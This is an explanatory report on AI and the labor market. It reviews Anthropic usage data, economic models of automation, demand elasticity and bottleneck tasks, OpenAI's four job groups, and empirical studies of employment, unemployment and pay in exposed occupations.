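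That does not mean the writer did a thirteenth of the work. One prompt can include notes, an outline and examples of earlier posts, and the writer may rewrite the result afterward. People who choose a programming tool to write blog posts probably also differ from those who use a chat window. Claude Code users were much more likely to use Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of models (54% of sessions against 10%), so Anthropic checked whether the choice of model could explain the gap in autonomy. Among conversations with the cheaper Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points, but this does not rule out differences between the users.

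Delegation also creates work that the conversation does not show, because someone has to supervise the agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the work week to read everything their agents produced. Employees instead built tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but any firm that delegates work faster than its staff can check the results will face the same problem.

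People also seem to stay more involved in better-paid work. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic compared work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations with those matched to the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the best-paid group, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, found that, among jobs with high Claude use, those with more augmentation paid modestly more. They caution that this pattern may change as each field settles on its own ways of using AI.

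### What the labels can show about jobs

An employer can need fewer hours of work even if every use of AI is collaborative. Steele and Cruz cite a study of about 5,000 call-center workers in which workers resolved 14% more calls per hour when AI suggested what to say to customers. The workers still handled every call, so this is augmentation in the ordinary sense. But a company with ten such workers and a fixed number of calls would need fewer than nine. It might keep all ten if faster service brought in more calls, but that depends on customer demand, not on how the workers use the tool.

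Handing over a task can also leave the worker better off. Suppose a saleswoman spends a quarter of her day on reports that Claude can now write from a single prompt. If she uses the time to visit more customers, her employer may want more people like her. If a separate clerk writes the reports, the clerk could lose the job to the same prompt. Steele and Cruz quote the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues: "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." Anthropic would label the conversation as directive in both cases.

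In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, people with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and ability to find a new job over the next year. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. They reported learning with AI at about the same rate as other users, though Anthropic notes that people can lose skills without realizing it. The pattern held for both early and late adopters, but it may still arise because people who are enthusiastic about AI are more willing to delegate to it. The survey would also have missed people who don't use Claude themselves, such as a clerk whose employer had set it up to process invoices.

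The labels also apply to one conversation or request at a time, while employers can change many tasks at once. People at companies Anthropic interviewed in 2026 said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it. A firm might merge two jobs because AI has made part of each quicker, even if the workers' conversations with AI were all collaborative.

The labels may still be informative about jobs when averaged over a whole occupation. Programs that answer customers' questions all day probably replace more work than people who ask Claude to check a translation, and the mistakes in individual labels may partly cancel out. Steele and Cruz report that economists who matched Anthropic's usage data to US payrolls found that young workers' employment losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks. That is better evidence than the split itself because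 it includes employment outcomes.

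## How automated tasks raise or lower the demand for workers

When AI takes over part of a job, employers may want fewer workers, about the same number, or more. The result depends mostly on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper and on what work is left for people. Economists worked out most of this reasoning for computers and industrial machines before language models existed.

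### Routine and nonroutine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a study of American jobs, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine tasks that involve solving problems or dealing with people. A thorough database search, for example, improves a lawyer's research. In their terms, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is one example. A task is nonroutine if nobody can write down the rules, often because people can do it without being able to explain how.

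Autor and colleagues matched government job descriptions with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine tasks took up less of Americans' work and nonroutine thinking and communicating took up more, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. Almost half of the shift's estimated effect on demand for college graduates came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same, which a count of workers by job title would miss.

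"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) gave driving through city traffic and deciphering scrawled handwriting on a check as examples of nonroutine work. Driverless taxis now operate in several US cities, and Claude is good at reading documents such as checks. Language models learn from examples, so an employer no longer has to spell out the rules of a task before giving it to a machine. The paper's categories are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do, though its distinction between replacing people in some tasks and helping them in others still holds.

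### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Later work added the question of what happens to total demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three effects:

- Displacement: a machine takes over tasks, so employers need less labor for each unit they produce.
- Productivity: production gets cheaper, which increases demand and with it the need for people in the tasks that machines don't do.
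- Reinstatement: new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

All three effects can happen at once when a data entry firm automates its typing. The firm needs fewer hours of typing, its lower prices bring in more documents to check, and someone may have to audit the AI system, which is a new task.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labor, but nothing guarantees that enough of them will appear. They attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Exposure scores can't measure the creation of new tasks because they start from a list of existing tasks.

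### How much more customers buy

Within one occupation, the balance between the displacement and productivity effects depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose workers used to need one hour to produce one unit of something, and AI now lets them do a quarter of that work in a tenth of the time. A unit takes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.775 hours. If wages stay the same and the price follows labor cost, the price also falls to 0.775 of what it was. With an elasticity of ε, customers buy 0.775^(−ε) times as many units, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

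employment = 0.775 × 0.775^(−ε) = 0.775^(1−ε)

At a demand elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 12%. At 1, the extra sales exactly make up for the time saved, and employment stays the same. At 2, employment rises by 29%, although each worker produces more than before.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas compares the elastic case to Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who noticed that coal consumption rose after steam engines became more efficient. Demand for typing invoices is probably inelastic, because a company has only so many invoices. Cheaper data entry might persuade it to digitize its old files, but that is a one-time job.

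The calculation assumes that the AI is free, that labor is the only cost, that the firm passes on all its savings, and that workers turn all the time they save into output. Changing some of these assumptions makes the result much worse for workers. If wages are only 40% of what the customer pays, the same time savings lower the price by 9%. If the AI instead does the whole quarter of the work by itself but costs 90% as much as the worker's time did, the firm needs 25% fewer hours per unit, but the price falls by only 2.5%.

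| Elasticity of demand | Employment in the basic example | If wages are 40% of the price | If the AI costs 90% as much as the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −12% | −19% | −24% |
| 1 | 0% | −15% | −23% |
| 2 | +29% | −6% | −21% |

When wages are 40% of the price, employment grows only if the elasticity of demand is above about 2.7. With the expensive AI, the elasticity would have to be above 11, which is hardly plausible for any product. Economists sometimes call this kind of automation "so-so" because it removes the work but saves the employer only a little money. A mediocre AI system can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one.

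Two of the assumptions may make the basic example too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the occupation. Wages can fall when employers need fewer people, which would save some of the jobs at lower pay. Demand can also become less elastic as the price drops, since customers eventually have as much as they want. OpenAI expects that AI could at some point make certain kinds of output so abundant that employment falls even in occupations where demand used to be elastic.

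### Bottleneck tasks

The example also leaves out how automation affects the remaining three-quarters of the job. A worker who spends less time on one task can spend more on the others, and in many jobs a mistake in any one task spoils the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to jobs in which machines take over some of the tasks.

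In their model, output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and the quality of a task depends on how much time the worker gives it. Take a job with four tasks that each get a quarter of the day, and set the quality of each one to 1, so that output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1. If AI takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 4/3, and output rises to (4/3)³, or about 2.4. The AI doesn't even have to be as good as the worker was. When it takes over *k* of *n* tasks, output rises as long as

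AI quality ÷ the worker's old quality > ((*n* − *k*) / *n*)^((*n* − *k*) / *k*)

For one task out of four, the right-hand side is 0.42, so the AI could do the task less than half as well as the worker did and the firm would still gain.

These gains are too large to take literally, though their direction is more believable. In Imas's model, quality rises in proportion to the time spent, without limit. A keyer with a third more time to compare entries with the originals will make fewer errors, but can't make fewer than zero.

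If a job's tasks depend on one another, automating some of them can raise a worker's pay, because the remaining tasks become the bottleneck for the whole job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement in such jobs because they add up tasks as if they were independent. They also find that automation may be worthwhile for a firm only if it automates several tasks together, even if AI improves smoothly.

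The protection ends, however, when the last task is automated. In the four-task job, a worker with only one task left produces four times the original output, so to match the worker, the AI would have to do that task four times as well as the worker originally did. But automating it saves the firm the entire wage, which is the point Imas emphasizes. A firm has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task when the worker has no other tasks to do. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who score much higher on exposure to language models.

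A commenter on Imas' article drew the further conclusion that bottleneck jobs would disappear abruptly. Workers would become more and more valuable until AI could do their last task, and then lose their jobs almost at once. If so, rising pay in an exposed occupation would not mean its jobs are safe.

Radiology is the usual example of a job that has survived the automation of a central task. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. US regulators have now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. But an aging population needs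 more scans anyway, so the shortage doesn't show how many radiologists hospitals would want if AI were the only thing that had changed.

### Expert and simple tasks

The effect on workers also depends on whether AI removes the hard or the easy parts of a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work, so an exposure score would treat them much the same. But computers took over the accounting clerks' simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that require training. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as calculating prices, and left counting and stocking.

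| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the supply of workers. A person can work in an occupation only if they can do its hardest remaining task. When that task is automated, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. When the simple tasks are automated, everyone in the occupation has to be good at the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

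To test this on 303 occupations, they compared the tasks in a 1977 government job dictionary with those in O*NET in 2018. They judged a task's expertise by its vocabulary, since specialized work tends to involve words that are rare in ordinary language. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to see lower pay and more employment relative to others, and those that lost simple tasks tended to see the opposite. Separately, occupations whose total number of tasks fell also shrank.

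The individual examples have other possible explanations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have declined because employers needed only so much accounting, which their model rules out by assuming an elasticity above one. The growth of large warehouses probably contributed to the rise in stock clerks. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying that satellite navigation took away the value of taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets, which lowered wages and led to many more drivers. Ride-hailing apps arrived at about the same time and let people drive without a taxi license, so navigation can't be the only cause.

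Appel and colleagues had no measure of the expertise needed for the tasks Claude is used for, so they trained a model to predict how many years of schooling each task requires. The average was 14.4 years for tasks in Claude's records and 13.2 for the whole economy, so removing the covered tasks would leave less-skilled work on average. Travel agents would lose itinerary planning and keep ticketing and payments, while property managers would lose record-keeping and keep negotiations. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, there might then be more travel agents, earning less, and fewer property managers, earning more.

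This prediction is tentative at best. Schooling is a poor measure of expertise in some trades, as Appel and colleagues note about electricians, whose wiring tasks need little formal education. The same reasoning suggests that the number of technical writers will grow, since they would also lose their more demanding tasks, but BLS projects only slow growth for that occupation. The calculation also treats tasks as completely removed, though people who bring their most difficult work to Claude often still have to supervise it.

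### Bottlenecks in the productivity estimates

Bottlenecks also affect estimates of how much AI will add to the economy. Appel and colleagues got their figure of 1.8 percentage points of extra US productivity growth a year by adding up the time savings on each task, weighted by its share of wages, and spreading the total over ten years. By adding tasks up this way, they implicitly assume that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another.

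They then varied that assumption through the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma). This is a different quantity from the elasticity of demand. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements and the slow ones hold back the rest. When it is above 1, workers can gain by specializing in the tasks that AI speeds up most. Applying their formula to the job in which AI does a quarter of the work ten times as fast gives these results:

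| σ | Extra output per worker in the example | Appel and colleagues' estimate for the US, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 29% | 0.7–0.9 points |
| 1 | 78% | 1.8 points |
| 1.5 (substitutes) | 114% | 2.2–2.6 points |

The 29% gain comes from the earlier example, where a unit took 0.775 hours (1 ÷ 0.775 is 1.29). With σ at 1, the worker still spends a quarter of the day on the task that AI speeds up but gets ten times as much of it done, which raises total output by 78%. That might describe someone whose clients want as many analyses as they can get. Teachers can prepare lessons faster but not teach them faster, so it doesn't describe them.

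Appel and colleagues didn't measure σ, so the lower estimate shows only how much the result depends on the value of σ. A value below 1 seems more likely for most jobs, because few employers have a use for ten times as much of one task and no more of the others. Accounting for Claude's failures as well lowers the estimate to 0.8 points using consumer data and 0.6 using API data. But these calculations used conversations from November 2025, and better models should succeed more often and remove some of the bottlenecks.

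### Displacement at scale

The people who expect large job losses generally think the bottlenecks won't last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best known of them. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) traces how his position has moved. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

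He sounded more hopeful in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. By the formula used above, employment stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall by 68%. In June, he wrote that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because it replicates human cognition so broadly (Business Today, 2026).

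This mainly disputes the idea that workers can move to new tasks when they lose old ones. In the past, workers who lost tasks to machines could take up new ones that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as people can, they lose that option. Amodei says he gives these warnings so that governments and companies have time to adapt. According to Fortune (2026), he proposes better data on displacement, incentives for firms to keep people employed, and possibly a universal basic income funded by taxes on the companies involved or on capital gains.

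Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagrees about the timing. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 McCrory had seen no significant effect of AI on the US labor market and didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed to bottlenecks, noting that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET and that people with more expertise in a subject get better results from it. He also accepted that standard economic models allow for much more drastic effects if AI starts to automate innovation.

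*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which McCrory co-authored, models three possible paths to 2030. In these scenarios, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes the extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and mostly replaces people. GDP ends up 32% larger, white-collar employment falls by more than 20%, and unemployment reaches nearly 12%, which is within Amodei's range.

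Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% in that scenario. If both figures use the same baseline, workers as a group earn about what they would have otherwise (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.59, compared with 0.60), and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. People whose jobs disappeared would still have large losses.

In his 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo considers a future economy where AI can do all valuable work. He separates work that is essential to growth from work that is useful but not essential. As computing power expands, machines take over all the essential work. People may keep some of the rest, but their wages come to depend on the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labor's share of total income approaches zero.

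*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that labor's share goes to zero only if computing power grows without limit. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many physical skills that are easy for people are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. If an essential physical task requires more computing power than will ever exist, people will keep doing at least some of it. The objection is fair, but it offers little reassurance to people in entry-level office jobs, whose tasks need relatively little computing power.

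A task that still needs a person doesn't guarantee much work overall either. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which people keep a job as long as it includes a core task AI can't do. Near full automation, the number of such jobs and the total paid in wages shrink at the same rate. Average pay in the remaining jobs can therefore hold steady while total labor income collapses, so studies of people who still have jobs might miss the collapse.

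### Expertise for more people

David Autor, who worked on both the 2003 study and the expertise model, is more hopeful about workers without college degrees. Computers took over much of the middle-skill office and factory work these workers used to do, and many of them moved into low-paid service jobs. According to Quartz, he argues that AI could reverse some of this by helping people with moderate training make decisions that now require a specialist. For example, a nurse might take on some of a doctor's work.

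Autor attaches conditions to this, including that workers get training and that employers use AI well. His research with Thompson suggests that if AI makes expert work accessible to more people, those who join the occupation gain, but the people already in it face more competition and their pay tends to fall. Slides from a 2026 MIT course describe what happens when an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks are the expert ones, employment rises and wages stay flat or fall, while if they are the simple ones, wages rise and employment stays flat or falls. Policymakers who want to "augment" workers therefore still have to choose which workers to favor.

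The hopeful case also depends on AI remaining an assistant. An AI that helps a nurse make a correct diagnosis today may be able to make it without the nurse in a few years, so moderately trained people could benefit for only a short time.

### Automation as a choice

Other economists think AI's effect on jobs depends on what people decide to build. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, that researchers, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to make machines that imitate people. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine can imitate them, and income and political influence shift to the machines' owners. If AI instead lets workers do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the gains. Daron Acemoglu has made a similar case for years, and points out that the US tax code favors spending on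 machines and software over spending on wages.

This partly contradicts Amodei's suggestion that job loss is intrinsic to the technology, but the incentives he proposes would only make sense if firms had a choice. McCrory told Axios that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize".

A developer usually can't tell whether a product will replace people, because that depends on customers' staffing decisions and on demand. Even software that only assists workers can let an employer cut staff, as in the call-center example. Taxes are more practical than trying to choose AI systems by their effect on workers, because taxes change the cost of employing someone whatever the technology and don't require anyone to classify systems as good or bad for workers.

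### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

In April 2026, OpenAI tried to combine several of these ideas into one classification of more than 900 US occupations. For each one, it asked whether AI could do a large part of the work, whether the job needs a person anyway, and whether lower prices would increase demand enough to make up for the time saved. A job can need a person because the law requires one, the work is physical, or the work depends on trust or care. Court reporters, for example, have one of the highest exposure scores, but in most jurisdictions a human has to certify the transcript.

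| Group | Share of jobs | Why a job belongs there | Work time AI could affect | Work time matched by ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too little extra demand | 90% | 24% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little extra demand | 67% | 15% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough extra demand | 72% | 23% |
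| Less immediate change | 46% | No strong pressure in any direction | 27% | 6% |

OpenAI stresses that these groups are not forecasts of job losses. Employment may also fall in the 24% of jobs due for reorganization, because a firm that still needs lawyers may need fewer of them. Together with the 18% labeled "high risk", that makes 42% of jobs facing some downward pressure.

The estimates of demand are the weakest part of the framework. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 model to estimate how much more customers would buy from each occupation if the price fell by 10%, and it acknowledges that these estimates are guesses. It reports elasticities of 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers, compared with 0.72 in a study of Wisconsin. In the example where a quarter of the work is done ten times as fast, employment falls by 14% with an elasticity of 0.4 and by 7% with 0.72. OpenAI also lists home health aides among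 the least elastic occupations, although it gives them a value of 0.8, about twice that of teachers. Software developers and graphic designers are among the most elastic. OpenAI sells AI to software developers, so it has an interest in that result, but the framework's more basic problem is that few measured elasticities exist to check it against.

ChatGPT use can't show whether OpenAI has correctly identified the jobs that need a person, or whether its guesses about demand are right. OpenAI cites ChatGPT use as support for its job groups because use is about three times as high in the high-risk jobs as in those with less immediate change. But use is almost the same in the jobs it expects to grow as in the high-risk ones. The differences in use mostly follow from exposure, since actual use in all four groups is between 22% and 31% of what the 2023 ratings would allow.

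OpenAI also acknowledges that the framework leaves out bottlenecks within jobs, so it may overstate how easily AI can replace people. So far, unemployment has risen most in the group where OpenAI expects the least change, by 0.6 percentage points between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with 0.3 points in each of the other groups.

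## Employment and unemployment in exposed occupations

OpenAI's comparison of unemployment across its four groups of jobs is a simple version of the test that most researchers use. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and check whether workers in exposed occupations did worse than other workers after a chosen date, usually ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For the workforce as a whole, most of these studies have found little or no effect on employment or unemployment. These results are good evidence against a collapse of office work so far, but much weaker evidence against smaller losses, because some of the tests could miss job losses affecting hundreds of thousands of people.

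### How the comparison works

The usual method for estimating AI's effect is difference-in-differences. Suppose unemployment rose from 2.5% to 3.3% among exposed workers after ChatGPT came out, and from 4.5% to 5.0% among unexposed workers. The estimated effect of AI is the first increase minus the second, or 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting the second increase removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. Comparing unemployment levels alone wouldn't show AI's effect, because office workers are less likely to be unemployed than construction workers even without new technology.

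The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is a strong assumption for the years since 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes probably hurt the white-collar occupations that score high on exposure, so a simple comparison may attribute their effects to AI.

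Trade policy can bias the result in the other direction. Tariffs mostly affect firms that make or move goods, whose workers tend to have low exposure scores. If factory workers lose their jobs because of tariffs, the gap between the two groups narrows, which could hide job losses that AI caused among office workers. Brookings adds that exposed occupations may differ from others in how easily people can do them from home and how much they rely on immigrant workers.

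Researchers try to rule out these causes by checking whether the groups moved together before the chosen date, leaving out technology firms, or adding interest rates to the model. They can also build a better comparison group with synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives the less exposed occupations weights so that their weighted average follows the same path as the exposed occupations before that date. This helps if the groups were already drifting apart, but not if a shock hit only one of them at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

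### Unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers

In a March 2026 labor market study for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% who had none. Unemployment rose much more among the unexposed workers during the pandemic because more of them had to work in person. After that, unemployment moved similarly in both groups. Since ChatGPT's release, it has risen slightly among the exposed workers relative to the unexposed, but the change is too small to distinguish from zero.

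Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It should therefore detect a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, when unemployment doubled. That would raise unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers from 3% to 6%. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, the rate in that quarter would rise to 43%.

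But the US has about 170 million workers, so the top quarter is about 42 million people, and one percentage point of that is more than 400,000. If AI had put 200,000 office workers out of work by early 2026, this test would probably have missed it.

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment because it measures harm most directly. But it can miss harm because people often don't stay unemployed. A data entry keyer who loses her job and takes a worse-paid one in a warehouse three weeks later soon counts as an employed warehouse worker. The test also can't detect a rise in unemployment that is the same for all workers. The researchers say they wouldn't attribute such a rise to AI, because AI still leaves many tasks unaffected.

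Independent researchers have found much the same thing. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, divided workers into five groups by exposure to AI and found that unemployment was rising among the most exposed and even faster among the least exposed (EIG 2025). But the two groups are very different. About 70% of the least exposed are men, so a downturn in construction or manufacturing could produce this pattern even if AI were also putting office workers out of work.

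Job counts look somewhat worse than unemployment rates. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs in total. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some types of secretaries and salespeople lost the most.

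If these occupations had grown as fast as the rest, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the increase in unemployment would have been a quarter of the smallest that Anthropic's test can detect, so the two results don't contradict each other. AI may not explain all of the shortfall, since secretarial work, for example, had been declining for decades before ChatGPT.

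### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has studied whether people are moving between occupations faster than usual. If chatbots were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. The lab's first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and a summary on the Brookings site describes the labor market in that period as mostly stable.

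The lab also compared the pace of change with the pace after earlier technologies arrived. Brookings notes that the mix of occupations had changed about as fast as it did after computers became a commercial product in 1984 and after the commercial internet began in 1996, and that the pace had not increased since ChatGPT's release. The mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but that period includes the pandemic, and the changes of the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s were larger still.

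Tracking the mix of occupations is good for detecting an upheaval but poor at detecting trouble in a few occupations. One measure of change is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Suppose an occupation employs 2% of all workers, roughly the share of customer service representatives, and loses a quarter of its jobs. If the people who lost them found work in other occupations, the measure would rise by only half a percentage point. The job losses would be severe for that occupation, but the rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in an economy of 170 million workers.

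In later work the lab has also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which looks for effects on the exposed occupations themselves. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in its newest release, from October 14, 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. It also found no clear link between AI's arrival and changes in the mix of occupations.

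### Danish workers who use chatbots

All of these studies infer AI's effect from a worker's occupation, without knowing whether the worker or the employer uses AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided this problem in Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to government records of people's jobs and pay. They asked workers in 11 exposed occupations about chatbots and followed the workers' earnings and hours in the records. Digital Applied (2026) puts the sample at 25,000 workers and 7,000 firms. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) summarizes the result as essentially no effect on wages or hours, although chatbots had become common in these occupations.

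Humlum and Vestergaard published a second wave in July 2026. By then nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, and there was still no measurable effect on earnings. They also found that chatbot users were already paid differently from non-users before ChatGPT existed. In a survey that compared the two groups' pay today, that older difference would look like an effect of AI.

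This is probably the best evidence that using a chatbot doesn't by itself change a worker's pay or hours, but it is less informative about displacement. If an employer needs fewer accountants because of AI, both those who use chatbots and those who don't may be affected, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect. The comparison also leaves out people the employer decided not to hire.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, followed firms instead of workers. It found that small firms that adopted AI early went on to hire less than their earlier growth would have predicted. Wages did not respond. These firms employ too few people to affect national employment, so a Danish study of the whole workforce would not have detected the slower hiring.

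### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Some studies find that exposed occupations have deteriorated, but the timing suggests that something other than AI started the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026; first posted in January and revised in October) uses monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. The records give each claimant's last occupation as one of 22 broad groups. A group's unemployment risk is its number of claimants divided by the number of people employed in it, which is roughly the chance that a worker from that group is claiming benefits in a given month.

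The researchers estimate that this risk would typically be 20% to 80% lower for a fully exposed group than for a group with no exposure. The gap began to close in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, risk rose from a low point in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT came out. If AI were the cause, one would expect the risk to climb as more employers adopted it.

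Frank and colleagues also considered whether GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI product that completes lines of code, could be responsible. It became widely available in June 2022. But the risk also rose for architects, engineers, lawyers and office staff, who had little use for it.

The estimated effect of AI exposure on unemployment risk depends on whether the model accounts for interest rates. Without them, exposure to AI seems to have raised unemployment risk considerably after November 2022. When the model allows exposed groups to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, the effect disappears, and the terms for AI exposure after ChatGPT explain less than an extra 0.1% of the variation.

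That doesn't prove that interest rates were the cause. The policy rate went from near zero to over 5% in about 16 months and then stayed high while chatbots spread, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Falling rates will provide a better test, because the exposed groups should regain their advantage if interest rates were responsible. But the Federal Reserve had reversed only about a quarter of the increase when the data end.

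The early start is harder to explain away, and it doesn't depend on any model of interest rates. Frank and colleagues point out that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT. Besides interest rates, they suggest the end of the pandemic hiring boom, the shift to remote work, and a change in US tax law as possible causes. From 2022, firms had to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years, which made developers more expensive to employ. They don't claim that any one of these was decisive.

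The paper has weaknesses as a test of AI's effect. Its 22 occupational groups are so broad that they put data entry keyers with medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast. Unemployment claims also miss many people who lose their jobs. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) cites BLS data showing that most unemployed people in 2022 never applied for benefits. In a few states, including California and Washington, computer workers' unemployment risk rose after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that the timing can't rule out AI as a cause there. A gift from Microsoft, which sells AI, partly funded the work, but the claims data are public, so others can check the result.

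In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found a growing employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The gap remains when they control for how sensitive jobs are to interest rates, which complicates the interest-rate explanation. Frank and colleagues note that the gap shrinks once the Stanford researchers account for education, which would fit a poor job market for new graduates in general.

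They argue more broadly that November 2022 is a bad dividing line. ChatGPT's release that month made the public much more aware of AI, but AI was improving before and after it. Employers may also act on what they expect AI to do. A study that uses this date can wrongly attribute to AI problems that were already under way. It can also understate a later effect. If AI began to eliminate jobs only in 2025, the average effect for 2023 to 2025 would be a third of the 2025 effect.

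### Pay

Employers who need less of some kind of work may offer smaller raises before they cut staff. Daron Acemoglu expects AI's effect in the US to appear mostly in wages, because American workers change jobs often and have a weak safety net, so those who lose out tend to accept lower pay instead of staying unemployed.

The estimate that has attracted the most attention comes from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) matched BLS data on pay and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to Anthropic's observed exposure scores. They counted occupations scoring at least 0.5 as highly exposed, including programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers. From 2023 on, inflation-adjusted pay in the highly exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less in total than in the others. Edlich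 and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

They found no significant effect on employment and concluded that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. The employment estimate, though, is almost as large as the one for pay. It is just much less precise. Their published standard errors imply the following ranges:

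| | Estimated change relative to less exposed occupations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after inflation | −6% | −10% to −3% |
| Employment | −6% | −21% to +11% |

The study's data are consistent with either a 20% fall in employment or a 10% rise, so they can't show that firms cut pay *instead of* jobs.

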